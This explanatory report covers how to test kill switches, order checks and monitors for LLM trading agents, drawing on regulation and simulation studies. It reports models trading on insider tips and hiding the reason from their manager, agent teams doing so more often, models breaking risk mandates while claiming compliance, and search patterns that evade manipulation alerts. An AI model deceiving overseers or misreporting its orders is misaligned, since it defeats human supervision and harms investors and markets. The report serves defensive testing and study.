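An automatic stop that takes effect after 2.5 seconds leaves the firm holding $625,000 of stock. If a person must first read the alert, decide and press a button, which takes another 30 seconds, the stop takes effect after 32.5 seconds and leaves the firm holding $8.125 million. If the price fell 1% before the firm could sell, it would lose $6,250 in the first case and $81,250 in the second, plus slippage, which would probably also be worse for the larger position.

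RTS 6 gives monitoring systems up to five seconds to raise an alert. At this rate, the agent could buy $1.25 million of stock before an alert was required. (Knight Capital's faulty orders in 2012 continued for about 45 minutes.) The stop command can also be delayed behind the orders it is supposed to stop. If it joins the end of a queue of 500 orders and the firm's system sends 50 a second, it will take effect ten seconds later, adding another $2.5 million in exposure. Testers should therefore measure how long the stop takes during a flood of orders, and developers should give the command a path separate from the order queue.

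Limits on quantity depend much less on reaction time. A $100,000 exposure limit that counts open orders would block this agent after 20 orders, or 0.4 seconds. If the agent sent orders ten times as fast, at 500 a second, it would reach the limit in 0.04 seconds and still buy no more than $100,000 of stock, whereas a stop based only on elapsed time would allow ten times the exposure. The limit works only if the code finishes each check before starting the next, which testers can verify by sending many orders at the same instant.

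### Why the control should not depend on the agent

Xia and colleagues describe LLM trading designs that check a proposed action through planning or reflection, in which the model reviews its own reasoning, before the execution code applies risk constraints. Reflection may catch some mistakes, but if the model has misread a price or misunderstood its limit, the same mistake can affect the review. Reflection is also slow. During one 240-second TradingAgents decision, a faulty order-sending program could buy $60 million of stock at the rate in the last example.

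Engineers use the term runtime assurance for designs in which a separate monitor watches a complex controller during operation and can take control away from it. The well-known Simplex design has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers can analyze thoroughly, and logic that selects between them. In an aircraft, the simple controller might just hold the plane level. In the trading account, it could cancel open orders and sell the stock on a fixed schedule.

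The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe, so it has to come before the limit. Let $L$ be the current loss measured at the best bid, $C(x)$ the slippage from selling all $x$ shares, and $L_{\max}$ the largest acceptable loss. The agent may stay in charge only while

$$L + C(x) < L_{\max}$$

In the order book from the first section, selling 1,000 shares cost 74 cents a share in slippage, or $740. To keep the final loss at $3,000, the monitor has to take over when the loss reaches $2,260, with the best bid at $97.74. If the order book has the same shape there, the sale brings in $97.00 a share and the account ends at $97,000. A real monitor would need a further margin for price changes while the sell order is on its way. Because it acts early, it would also sell on some days when the price falls to $97.74 and then recovers.

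The design gives a weaker guarantee in trading than in flight. Aircraft engineers can calculate how far a plane will drop during a recovery, at least within known conditions, but nobody can put a firm upper bound on $C(x)$ because other traders can cancel their bids at any time.

The monitor also has to work independently of the agent. It should calculate the account's value from the broker's records, not from a summary that the agent writes, and the agent should not have a password to change the limits. If the agent and monitor share a price feed, one frozen feed disables both. A fault-injection test can check the monitor's independence by stopping the agent's program, or making it report a profit during a market crash, and confirming that the monitor still takes over.

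### What the trading rules require

RTS 6 requires firms to test that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off where necessary. They must do this outside their live trading environment, in a test environment that may belong to the firm, an exchange or a vendor. This protects the market from the test but removes the live connections that several parts of the kill switch depend on. Conformance tests partly make up for this by checking that the firm's system interacts with the exchange's matching logic as intended and processes its data correctly. A firm must run them when it first connects to the exchange, before it deploys or materially updates an algorithm, and after a material change to the exchange's systems.

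Before deployment, the firm must also set limits on the number of securities, the price, value and number of orders, the positions, and the number of exchanges. The regulation's introduction says these limits should be cautious and the firm should monitor a newly deployed algorithm more intensively. After a predetermined number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on.

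Once a year, the firm has to run a stress test with twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test covers the controls as well as the trading system, so the kill switch has to withstand the doubled load too. The load is based on the firm's own recent history, so a firm that wants to test for a runaway program has to go beyond the legal minimum. If an agent normally sends at most ten orders a second, the required test load is 20, while the faulty agent above sent 50. ESMA concedes that the whole trading process is harder to stress-test than the message load, and asks only for "a reasonable level of assurance" for that process.

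The firm must be able to cancel open orders (Article 12) and to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions (Article 14). Article 14 also requires alternative arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions, which the firm must test annually. The regulation doesn't specify whether to halt trading or liquidate positions. That seems right, because selling a large position at once could cause disorder.

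The US rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that give customers access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires them to establish, document and maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures. According to FINRA, the controls include credit and capital limits and checks for erroneous or duplicate orders before they reach the exchange. Firms must review the controls' effectiveness at least once a year, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page describes periodic testing as the basis for a yearly certification by the chief executive.

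These duties fall on the firms, and the person who connects an agent to a $100,000 brokerage account is usually only a customer. The broker's limits have to protect the broker and the market, but they may well allow the customer to lose far more than 3%. The operator still has to build and test the 3% limit.

Both sets of rules were in use as of the latest supervisory publications, which are ESMA's February 2026 briefing for RTS 6 and FINRA's December 2025 report for Rule 15c3-5. The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the current version of Article 12 on the official UK website dates from July 2023. According to the website, its text is missing some amendments by UK regulators, so a UK firm can't rely on it alone.

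### What supervisors have found

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Many ran the checks on an internal server so that an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. They also introduced algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades in the live market. Simulation was more uneven. Some firms used invented scenarios, past periods of market stress or both, while the tests at others lacked sophistication or didn't appear to cover a wide range of conditions. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations (formal assurances from a firm) with two of the ten to make sure they made progress.

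ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024, after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which began with an erroneous order at Citigroup. They found that most firms had such controls but set them up and managed them in different ways that were "not always robust". ESMA's 2026 briefing responds with more detailed expectations about testing. Firms should test pre-trade controls before deployment, after a major change to the algorithm that governs them, and after an incident or market change that casts doubt on them. They should also count how often each control triggers. ESMA (2026) described the briefing as non-binding when it was published, but the underlying duties in RTS 6 bind firms.

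In the US, FINRA found firms with unreasonable thresholds, firms that relied on several separate control systems without checking the total across them, and firms that used vendors' controls without understanding how they worked. An agent with a $100,000 exposure limit can buy $200,000 of stock if it trades through two systems that each enforce the limit without sharing records. A boundary test on either system would pass, so the tester has to send orders through both at once and compare the total with the limit.

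These reviews are better evidence about controls on orders than about kill switches. The FCA relied mainly on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings, and it doesn't mention kill switches in its published findings. ESMA's 2024 exercise concerned pre-trade controls. FINRA recommends checking that hard blocks trigger when they should, but doesn't report how many firms run this check or how often the blocks fail.

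ESMA lists changes to kill switch logic among the reasons to consider retesting, along with replacing a data feed or retraining a machine learning component. It also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For an LLM agent, the list can sensibly be read to include a new model version from the vendor. Even if the firm's own code is unchanged, the new version might send orders faster or in a different format, and the controls have to handle them correctly.

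## Order checks tested on language-model traders in a simulated order book

Nandi and colleagues built TradeGauntlet, a simulated exchange, to measure which orders an LLM agent sends and how much of its ordinary work an order check obstructs. A scripted test can't show either, because it sends only the orders that a tester thinks of. They ran 1,440 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with its Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model fees came to $18.60, so an operator could afford to repeat a test of this size after every change of prompt or model.

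### The exchange and its checks

TradeGauntlet's matching engine fills the best-priced orders first, and the oldest first when prices are equal. The background book has 10 lots at each of three price levels on each side, and the program restores it every second. Random market orders of up to two lots arrive every ten seconds. The stock's underlying value moves by at most one tick, the smallest price step, every 30 seconds.

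The program draws all these random numbers before a session starts. Sessions with and without a gate therefore get the same underlying value and random orders, so a difference between them can't come from an easier market. It can still come from the LLM, which makes new decisions in each session.

The per-order gate rejects a limit order for more than twice the usual quantity at the best price, which here means more than 20 lots. It also rejects orders that would occupy a third price level on one side or trade against the account's own waiting orders. The aggregate gate adds a 20-lot cap on the account's total waiting orders on each side. Both gates can also block new orders from an account that has recently cancelled more than 90% of its orders.

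The aggregate cap is mainly a defense against spoofing, which is placing orders one doesn't intend to trade in order to move the price. Six buy orders for 10 lots add as much apparent demand to the book as one order for 60, but the per-order gate stops only the single large order. Nandi and colleagues ran a script that used the six small orders on 40 market paths. It earned an average of 22 tick-lots per session (a tick-lot is one tick of price on one lot), with or without the per-order gate, and lost 26 under the aggregate gate. Wang and colleagues' trading agent has similar limits on each trade and on total exposure. It also caps the money at stake across related contracts on the same event, so that an agent can't split one large bet among them.

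A separate detector checks the resulting orders and trades for four patterns. One is a self-trade, in which the account is both buyer and seller. The other three are a very large cancelled order, cancelled orders at three or more prices, and several cancelled orders that are large in total. They count only if the account traded on the opposite side while the orders were waiting.

Nandi and colleagues score each control on detection, prevention and cost. Detection is the share of sessions with an alert. Cost includes lost trades and false alerts. For prevention, they run the same strategy twice under the same gate, once with prices that react to displayed orders and once with prices that don't, and compare the final wealth $V$:

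$$D = V_{\text{reacting}} - V_{\text{not reacting}}$$

A gate prevents more if it leaves a smaller $D$. $D$ doesn't measure manipulation as such, because an honest trader's orders also move prices. In one comparison, a patient market maker had a larger $D$ than any of the manipulative patterns.

### Self-trades by Haiku and Sonnet

Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders, its trades and the reasons any orders were rejected, and replied with new orders. It had to either buy 40 lots cheaply or act as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the spread. In half the sessions, the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

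Neither model triggered an alert on the buying task. This is weak evidence of good conduct because all four patterns require an agent to trade on the opposite side or with itself, which an agent that only buys can't do.

All the alerts in market making were self-trades, which happened when the model placed a new order that crossed one of its own earlier quotes. The table shows the sessions with no gate and with the aggregate gate. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the quantities bought and sold.

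| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-trade | Mean two-sided fills (lots) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
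| Haiku, reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The reminder seems to have reduced Sonnet's self-trading. Averaged over sessions with and without the gate, it lowered the share of sessions with a self-trade by 11 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 20), with no detectable loss of fills. The interval is wide partly because each group of 30 sessions used only 15 market paths, each run once with reacting prices and once without.

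For Haiku, which rarely traded with itself, the same reminder reduced fills by 2.8 lots and had no detectable benefit. The size of that reduction is a little uncertain because the analysis dropped sessions in which the model sent an unreadable reply. In market making, this removed 45 of Haiku's 360 sessions with the reminder and 4 of the 360 without it.

The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. It rejected 89 orders, including 63 for occupying too many price levels, 16 for crossing Sonnet's own orders, and only nine for exceeding the aggregate cap. An operator who wanted only to stop self-trades could probably use the self-crossing check alone and lose fewer fills, but the study did not test this.

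Short sessions can also understate how much order checks reduce trading. For a scripted market maker that trades in large quantities, the aggregate gate reduced volume by 14% in a 12-minute session and by 75% in a one-hour session. The block on accounts that cancel too often uses a 30-minute window, and it stopped the market maker repeatedly in the longer session.

### Zero alerts by construction

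Both gates reduced self-trades to zero by rejecting the orders that the alert would have caught, which is the problem described in the first section. Sonnet kept submitting such orders, as the 16 rejections show.

The alert for several large cancelled orders can't trigger either. It requires at least 30 lots on one side, three times the usual quantity at the best price, but the aggregate gate accepts an order only if the total stays at or below 20. Trades and cancellations can only shrink an order after it is accepted, so the total can't reach 30.

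Nandi and colleagues prove this for changing market depth too. Let the gate's cap be $m$ times the depth when an order arrives, and let the alert need $k$ times the largest depth $d_{\max}$ recorded for any order in the group. When the gate accepts the last order $j$, the total is at most

$$m\,d_j \le m\,d_{\max} < k\,d_{\max}$$

whenever $m < k$, so the alert can't occur. The script with six small orders triggered this alert on all 40 market paths without a gate, on all 40 with the per-order gate and on none with the aggregate gate. Its instructions were the same throughout.

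The zero is still a good result for the gate, which did block those orders. To learn about the agent, the operator can count the rejected orders or turn the gate off in simulation. With the gate off, though, the agent may behave differently because it has no rejections to learn from.

### Order patterns that the alerts missed

Sonnet and Haiku were pursuing legitimate tasks, so their sessions couldn't show how the alerts would perform against a trader trying to avoid them. Nandi and colleagues therefore used a search program to vary the size, placement and timing of orders. It favored patterns that gained from price reactions and penalized those that raised alerts. They ran 24 searches under different gates and price reactions, then tested each winning pattern on 100 new market paths. None of these 2,400 sessions raised an alert. In one market with strong price reactions and no gate, the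 winning pattern gained about 81% as much as the script with six small orders, which had raised an alert on every path.

These patterns still lost money overall because the price reaction recovered only part of the spread they paid. They also depended on the simulator's calm prices. On recorded price paths, the patterns found without a gate raised alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods, depending on the stock and the assumed reaction. A new search on recorded prices found patterns that raised alerts in three or four of 30 periods, but in one of the three settings these kept less than a third of the gain, and in another they had no detectable gain.

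When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to do the searching, it refused in all 240 rounds. This is reassuring about Sonnet with that prompt, but the alert rules are no stronger against a person or an ordinary search program.

A learned detector did much better, flagging all 2,400 sessions. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on seven features of each session, such as the share of displayed quantity that the account cancelled. Its training examples came from the same family of patterns as the test sessions, so the perfect score doesn't show that it would catch other kinds of manipulation. It also flagged 15 of 100 legitimate sessions by the large market maker. At that rate, a broker supervising 1,000 sessions by such traders, one of them manipulative, would get about 150 false alerts.

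LLMs don't yet seem to detect manipulative orders better than a simple statistical model. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLMs with a logistic regression on artificial trading records. The regression scored 89% on F1, which combines the share of manipulative orders found with the share of alerts that are correct. The LLMs scored between 61% and 71%. The regression had the advantage of learning from 900 labeled examples, while the LLMs received none. The LLMs also relied on account names that hinted at a trader's role, and their scores fell by 8 to 18 points when Luo and colleagues replaced these with neutral names.

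### How strongly do prices react?

A cap on displayed orders prevents manipulation only to the extent that displayed orders move prices. TradeGauntlet's simplest price reaction uses the imbalance between the total buy quantity $B$ and sell quantity $A$ in the book:

$$I = \frac{B-A}{B+A}$$

If $I$ exceeds a threshold of 0.4, prices rise by two ticks. The background book has 30 lots on each side. Adding 60 lots of buy orders gives $I = (90-30)/120 = 0.5$, so prices rise. Under the aggregate gate, the trader can add only 20 lots, which gives $I = (50-30)/80 = 0.25$, so prices don't move. The gate appears to prevent this manipulation completely at a threshold of 0.4, but at 0.2 the 20 permitted lots are enough to raise prices, and the script keeps its full gain of 48 tick-lots. Nandi and colleagues chose the threshold themselves, so they also tested price reactions estimated from market data.

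Records of five Nasdaq stocks from 21 June 2012 were used to measure how well the order imbalance predicted the price change over the next second. In half-spreads, the effect per unit of imbalance was substantial for Microsoft (0.48) and Intel (0.35) but at most 0.03 for Apple, Amazon and Google. In ticks, the five stocks were fairly similar, at 0.13 to 0.24. Apple, Amazon and Google therefore appear unaffected by imbalance only if the half-spread figures are carried over into the simulator, where a half-spread and a tick are the same size. The data also can't show what happens when one trader adds orders on purpose, because the same causes may lead ordinary buy orders to accumulate and prices to rise.

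In the first search with the reaction fitted to Microsoft, the 20-lot cap removed almost none of the gain. Larger searches found better patterns for the market without a gate, and comparing the best results gave a reduction of about 44%. When Nandi and colleagues let only orders near the best price affect the market, the cap again had no measurable benefit. I wouldn't rely heavily on any one of these figures.

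*ABIDES*, the agent-based simulator from the first section, offers a different check because nobody programs a price reaction into it directly. In a market with 1,116 of its background traders, Nandi and colleagues displayed orders one tick behind the best price. They compared the price movement after one second with that in an otherwise identical market without those orders.

| Displayed quantity, relative to usual depth | Movement in *ABIDES* (half-spreads) | Prediction from the Microsoft data |
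|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 times | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 times | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 6 times | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The prediction is accurate for small displays, but in *ABIDES* a display six times as large moved the price no further. If real traders respond like that, manipulators earn less from large displays than the fitted reaction implies, and limiting display size has less effect. But *ABIDES* is also a model, so the comparison shows how much the results depend on the assumed reaction, not which assumption is right.

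The price reaction can even determine whether an agent learns to manipulate. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes an experiment in *ABIDES* in which a learning trader, told only to maximize profit, discovered spoofing. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) cites a similar finding from 2022, in a market with other traders who looked at the order book. In a backtest, displayed orders can't move the recorded prices, so spoofing earns nothing and an agent has no reason to learn it. An agent could therefore pass a conduct test in a backtest and then start spoofing in a market where prices react to its orders.

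### Insider tips

An order check can't detect a violation that doesn't appear in the order. A purchase of 500 shares looks the same whether the agent read a public report or received an illegal tip about a merger. The firm could block trading in that stock, but only if it knew about the tip.

In 2023, the AI safety organization Apollo Research tested GPT-4 in the role of an investment manager under pressure to perform. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how the model received an insider tip, traded on it and then hid the reason from its fictional manager, though the prompt hadn't told it to lie.

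Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the scenario with seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, which are well behind the leading models of 2026. They combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. Adding agents made this violation more likely. Teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, one proposed a strategy and one decided, traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs.

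These percentages don't predict how often such models would break the law in operation. They weight ruthless instructions and threats to the agent's existence the same as milder conditions, without adjusting for how often each would occur, and all the runs concern one story about one merger. The percentages are more useful for comparing interventions. When the agent's existence was threatened and its instructions were ethical, training on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, reduced the rate at which teams maintained a false story under questioning from 80% to 3%.

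Shkolnikov objects that the original experiment supplied both the role and the objective, so it doesn't show that the model had a deceptive aim of its own. An operator may not care much about that distinction, since the illegal trade is equally costly either way. In his new experiments, two open-weight models leaned more towards concealing the tip when the manager didn't already know about it, by 33 and 13 percentage points on average. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones, so a test that uses a single wording could make the same model look either very deceptive or almost harmless.

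### Risk mandates

Luo and colleagues gave LLMs a simulated $100,000 account to trade for ten days under a risk mandate, a set of limits such as a ban on trading after a large price move. They included price jumps of about 15% in both directions so that these limits would apply. Orders didn't affect prices, and every accepted order filled completely.

The code rejected an average of 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. These averages count a session with no orders as a rejection rate of zero, and Astra placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions. Dividing each average by the share of sessions with orders gives about 15% for Astra and 13% for Claude Fable, which reverses their ranking. The difference is small, and I wouldn't call either model safer on this evidence. But an agent can improve its score by being inactive, without understanding the rules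 any better.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to their orders. In one case from an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", then tried to sell 900 shares and claimed to be following every rule. These explanations can also mislead an LLM that checks the orders. Claude Fable approved 8 of 128 forbidden orders when it had only the rules, the account and the order. It approved 19 when it also had the trader's explanation. When it was also explicitly told to check the order, it approved 2.

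Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, found a related gap in portfolio management, where agents often chose allocations that did not follow their own stated analysis. This happened both in a year-long backtest and in four weeks of paper trading. Operators therefore have to check what an agent bought, even when its analysis is cautious.

Profit doesn't show whether a trader followed the rules. In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs paper-trade for 30 days under written rules while a program checked their decisions. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both earned a little over 5.7%, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 out of 1 for following the rules and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the mandatory rules alone was 68%.

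*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reported better results. It tested four agents against limits the agents declared themselves, and 97.5% of the total loss fell within the declared budgets. At the 95th percentile, though, losses on individual positions exceeded the declared risk by 2% to 14%, which still counted as a pass. One of the 24 runs broke the limit of five simultaneous positions. If the runs were independent, the true breach rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

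## Halts and loss limits when many agents trade at once

The experiments in the last section put one LLM agent, or one small team, into each market. In practice, hundreds of people may run similar agents on the same stock, and together these agents can crash the price even if each one stays within its own limits. Wang and Saxena simulated this situation, and their results bear on whether a breached loss limit should stop an agent or sell its position.

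### Missing controls in 15 published designs

Wang and Saxena first rated 15 published trading agents with a framework they call FARSIGHT. Four of its nine criteria concern market stress, specifically whether the design detects a crash early, reacts quickly, contains losses and recovers afterwards. Of the resulting 60 ratings, none gave full credit and 39 gave no credit, which means only that the agent's paper doesn't describe the control.

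None of the seven designs with public code enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the LLM, although readers of the papers might think otherwise. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. FinAgent's code includes a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never calls it. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the LLM fills in on its report.

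An LLM, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of the code reading, in three separate runs per release. The runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. The model was given the human ratings, which may have influenced its own, but another model later checked the 14 main claims against the code and confirmed them all.

### Three models and a fake headline

Wang and Saxena measured how such agents trade by giving three LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) 108 market situations in which they held 300 shares. The situations combined three stocks, nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, and a holding that was either new or already down 3%. Half also included an unsourced headline that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. Each model answered every situation three times with an order to buy, sell or hold.

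With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases, and the orders covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in eight of nine cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its holding was new, but sometimes sold if the holding was losing money. The rates for single situations are rough because each comes from nine answers.

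The models also sold in response to hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything after a fake press release from 2000, which had cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold after a false tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press account in 2013, while Luna usually held and wrote that the report needed confirmation.

The 2013 tweet also showed a risk of testing on old news. It named Barack Obama, which Wang and Saxena changed to "the President" for the main test. Gemini then sold in 96% of cases. With the original name, it sold in only 28%, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. An operator who had tested Gemini on the original tweet might have concluded that it was good at spotting false reports, when it had apparently memorized this one.

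### The simulated market

The market contains one stock with a constant true value of $100 and runs for an hour in one-second steps. If $p_t$ is the price at second $t$, the next price is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \lambda_t\,\bigl(F_t + 80\,(100 - p_t)\bigr) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $F_t$ is the net number of shares that the agents and any large seller buy in that second (negative when they sell) and $\varepsilon_t$ is a small random movement. The term $80\,(100 - p_t)$ represents value traders, who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. The price impact $\lambda_t$ is the price change per share. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold as the price becomes more volatile, to imitate the way liquidity disappears in a crash.

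Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, the delay measured for TradingAgents. The agents start at different points in this cycle. To avoid paying for LLM calls, the program draws each decision from the measured percentages, interpolating between the tested situations. An agent that decides to sell puts all its shares in one order.

One of three shocks starts ten minutes into the hour: a fake headline, an outside seller selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or an outside seller selling 220,000 over five minutes. The headline reaches each agent with a probability of 14/15, because 14 of the 15 published designs take news as input. The larger sale imitates the 2010 Flash Crash.

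Without any agents, the value traders' rule almost completely determines how far these sales lower the price. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second. The price stops falling when the value traders buy 200 shares a second, which happens when the price is 200/80 = $2.50 below the true value. The average fall in the simulation was 2.6%. For the larger sale, of 733 shares a second, the same calculation gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulated fall was 9.2%.

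### How 400 agents crash the price

The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the smaller outside sale. If the headline reaches 14 out of 15 agents and those agents all sell within one 240-second cycle, they sell about 470 shares a second. By the same calculation, the price should fall by almost $6. With DeepSeek agents, it fell 9.6% on average. The difference probably arises because orders arrive in bunches after liquidity has thinned, since one 300-share order lowers the price by 60 cents when the impact is at its maximum.

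Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a price fall of at least 5%. After the headline, every run with 400 agents crashed, whichever model's decisions the agents followed. With DeepSeek agents, 2% of runs crashed with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. The investors behind the 400 agents lost 5.2% of their holdings even though the price soon recovered, because their agents had sold near the bottom. Someone could have exploited the crash without hacking any agents, by selling borrowed shares before posting the headline and buying them back at the lower price.

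Agents can also deepen a crash without false news. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the 9.2% fall grew to 17.3% and the 2.6% fall grew to 6.7%, because DeepSeek tends to sell when prices fall and its holding is losing money. Gemini agents deepened the larger fall only to 10.8%. Luna agents had no effect on either fall, since Luna doesn't trade on price changes alone.

In some runs, Luna made each decision live during the ten minutes after the headline, as a check on the lookup table. These decisions used prices that the other agents had already moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, the same as with the table.

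### Freezes, loss limits and source checks

Wang and Saxena then added three controls that the published designs lack. An automatic freeze, which doesn't wait for the LLM, blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes when the price falls by more than three times its normal one-minute variation. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and it comes with a cap of 300 shares per account. Source confirmation lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source reports the same news.

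The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents, except in the last row, which shows the market without agents. That row is the best result controls on the agents could reasonably achieve.

| Control | Fake headline | Smaller outside sale | Larger outside sale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source confirmation | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
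| Loss limit that halts | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All except the exchange pause | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Source confirmation completely prevents the headline crash but can't help when agents react to prices. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for a random half of the 400 agents, as might happen if a second news site copied the first, 88% of runs crashed.

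The loss limit works very well against the larger sale, but this is partly because DeepSeek sells mostly when its holding is down by about 3%, which is also when the limit stops it. A model that sold after a 1% loss would place its orders before the limit stopped it. The headline exposes the same problem because agents sell before they have lost anything, and 6% of runs still crashed.

The freeze is the most useful single control here. It blocks the agents' orders, including those from agents still deciding, but lets the value traders keep buying. However, every simulated agent had the freeze. If only half of 400 agents had it, the other 200 could still sell, and 200 agents without controls were enough to crash the market in 92% of runs.

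### Why the exchange pause missed the fall

Limit Up-Limit Down is the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks. In the simulated version, the price can't fall more than 5% below its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that boundary for 15 seconds, all trading stops for five minutes. The pause started in none of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. (The 300 runs reuse 50 random seeds, so a cautious upper bound on how often it would start in this market is 5.8%, not 1%.)

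The rule misses the crash because the agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, and the average falls along with the price. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The five-minute average is then $96.80, and 5% below that is $91.96, so the price is still four cents above the boundary. If the same fall had been set to take ten seconds, the price would have hit the boundary at about $95 and trading would probably have stopped.

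During the larger outside sale, the trading pause did start, about twice per run. But the agents' orders waited until trading resumed, and the price still fell 12.9%. So an operator can't assume the exchange will stop a crash before the agent's own controls have to.

### Halt or liquidate

The loss limit in the table halts the agent. Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss that sells the position at the same 3% threshold. With this stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first agents to reach their thresholds sell, which lowers the price and triggers other agents' stop-losses. The 50 exceptions are probably the runs that combined Luna agents with the smaller outside sale. In those runs, the sale lowers the price by only 2.6%, so the stop-loss never triggers.

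With both the freeze and the stop-loss switched on, the price still collapsed in all 150 runs with the larger outside sale, because stop-loss orders bypass the freeze. Developers could make the freeze block those orders too, but then the stop-loss wouldn't sell when it was needed.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Selling the agents' 120,000 shares in a single second would lower the price by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48, even before liquidity thins. In a real market, a stock worth $100 would probably attract many new buyers at $60, but the simulation has only its original value traders, who keep following the same rule. Even in a real market, the first sales would trigger more if stop-loss orders arrived faster than buyers.

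If all 400 agents sell at once, they all get terrible prices. The operator in the first section, whose $100,000 account sells at a 3% loss, would never discover this by testing one agent at a time. Liquidation can look like the better choice for a single account, because if one agent sells its 300 shares while the other 399 halt, the price moves by only 12 cents and the agent's owner avoids any further fall.

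A halt might also trap investors in a stock whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the freeze and the halting limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. This is good evidence against selling within minutes of bad news, but the simulation lasted an hour and the true value changed only once. If a stock falls 3% every day for a week, a halted account keeps losing money until somebody decides what to do with the shares.

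### The cost of false halts

The freeze sometimes triggers when nothing is wrong, because the agents' own trades move the price. Even in a calm market, one 300-share sale lowers the price by 12 cents, while random movements are typically about one cent a second. The freeze triggered 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, which trade more. The Gemini agents could therefore have spent up to 24 minutes of each calm hour unable to send orders.

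Raising the threshold from three to five times the normal variation reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. The higher threshold and the loss limits together still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents, so the higher threshold may well be better for agents that trade often.

The position cap also reduces trading in calm hours. Every agent already holds 300 shares, so a 300-share cap stops it from buying until it sells some. With the freeze and this cap, Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings per calm hour, compared with 9.8% without controls. A 600-share cap brought trading back to 9.8% and changed the falls under the loss limit by at most 0.1 percentage points.

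### Which results depend on the assumptions?

Wang and Saxena repeated the DeepSeek runs, changing one assumption at a time. The table shows some of the changes. The results for the main setting differ slightly from the figures above because they come from 30 runs instead of 50.

| Setting | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Larger sale, no agents | Larger sale, 400 agents |
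|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
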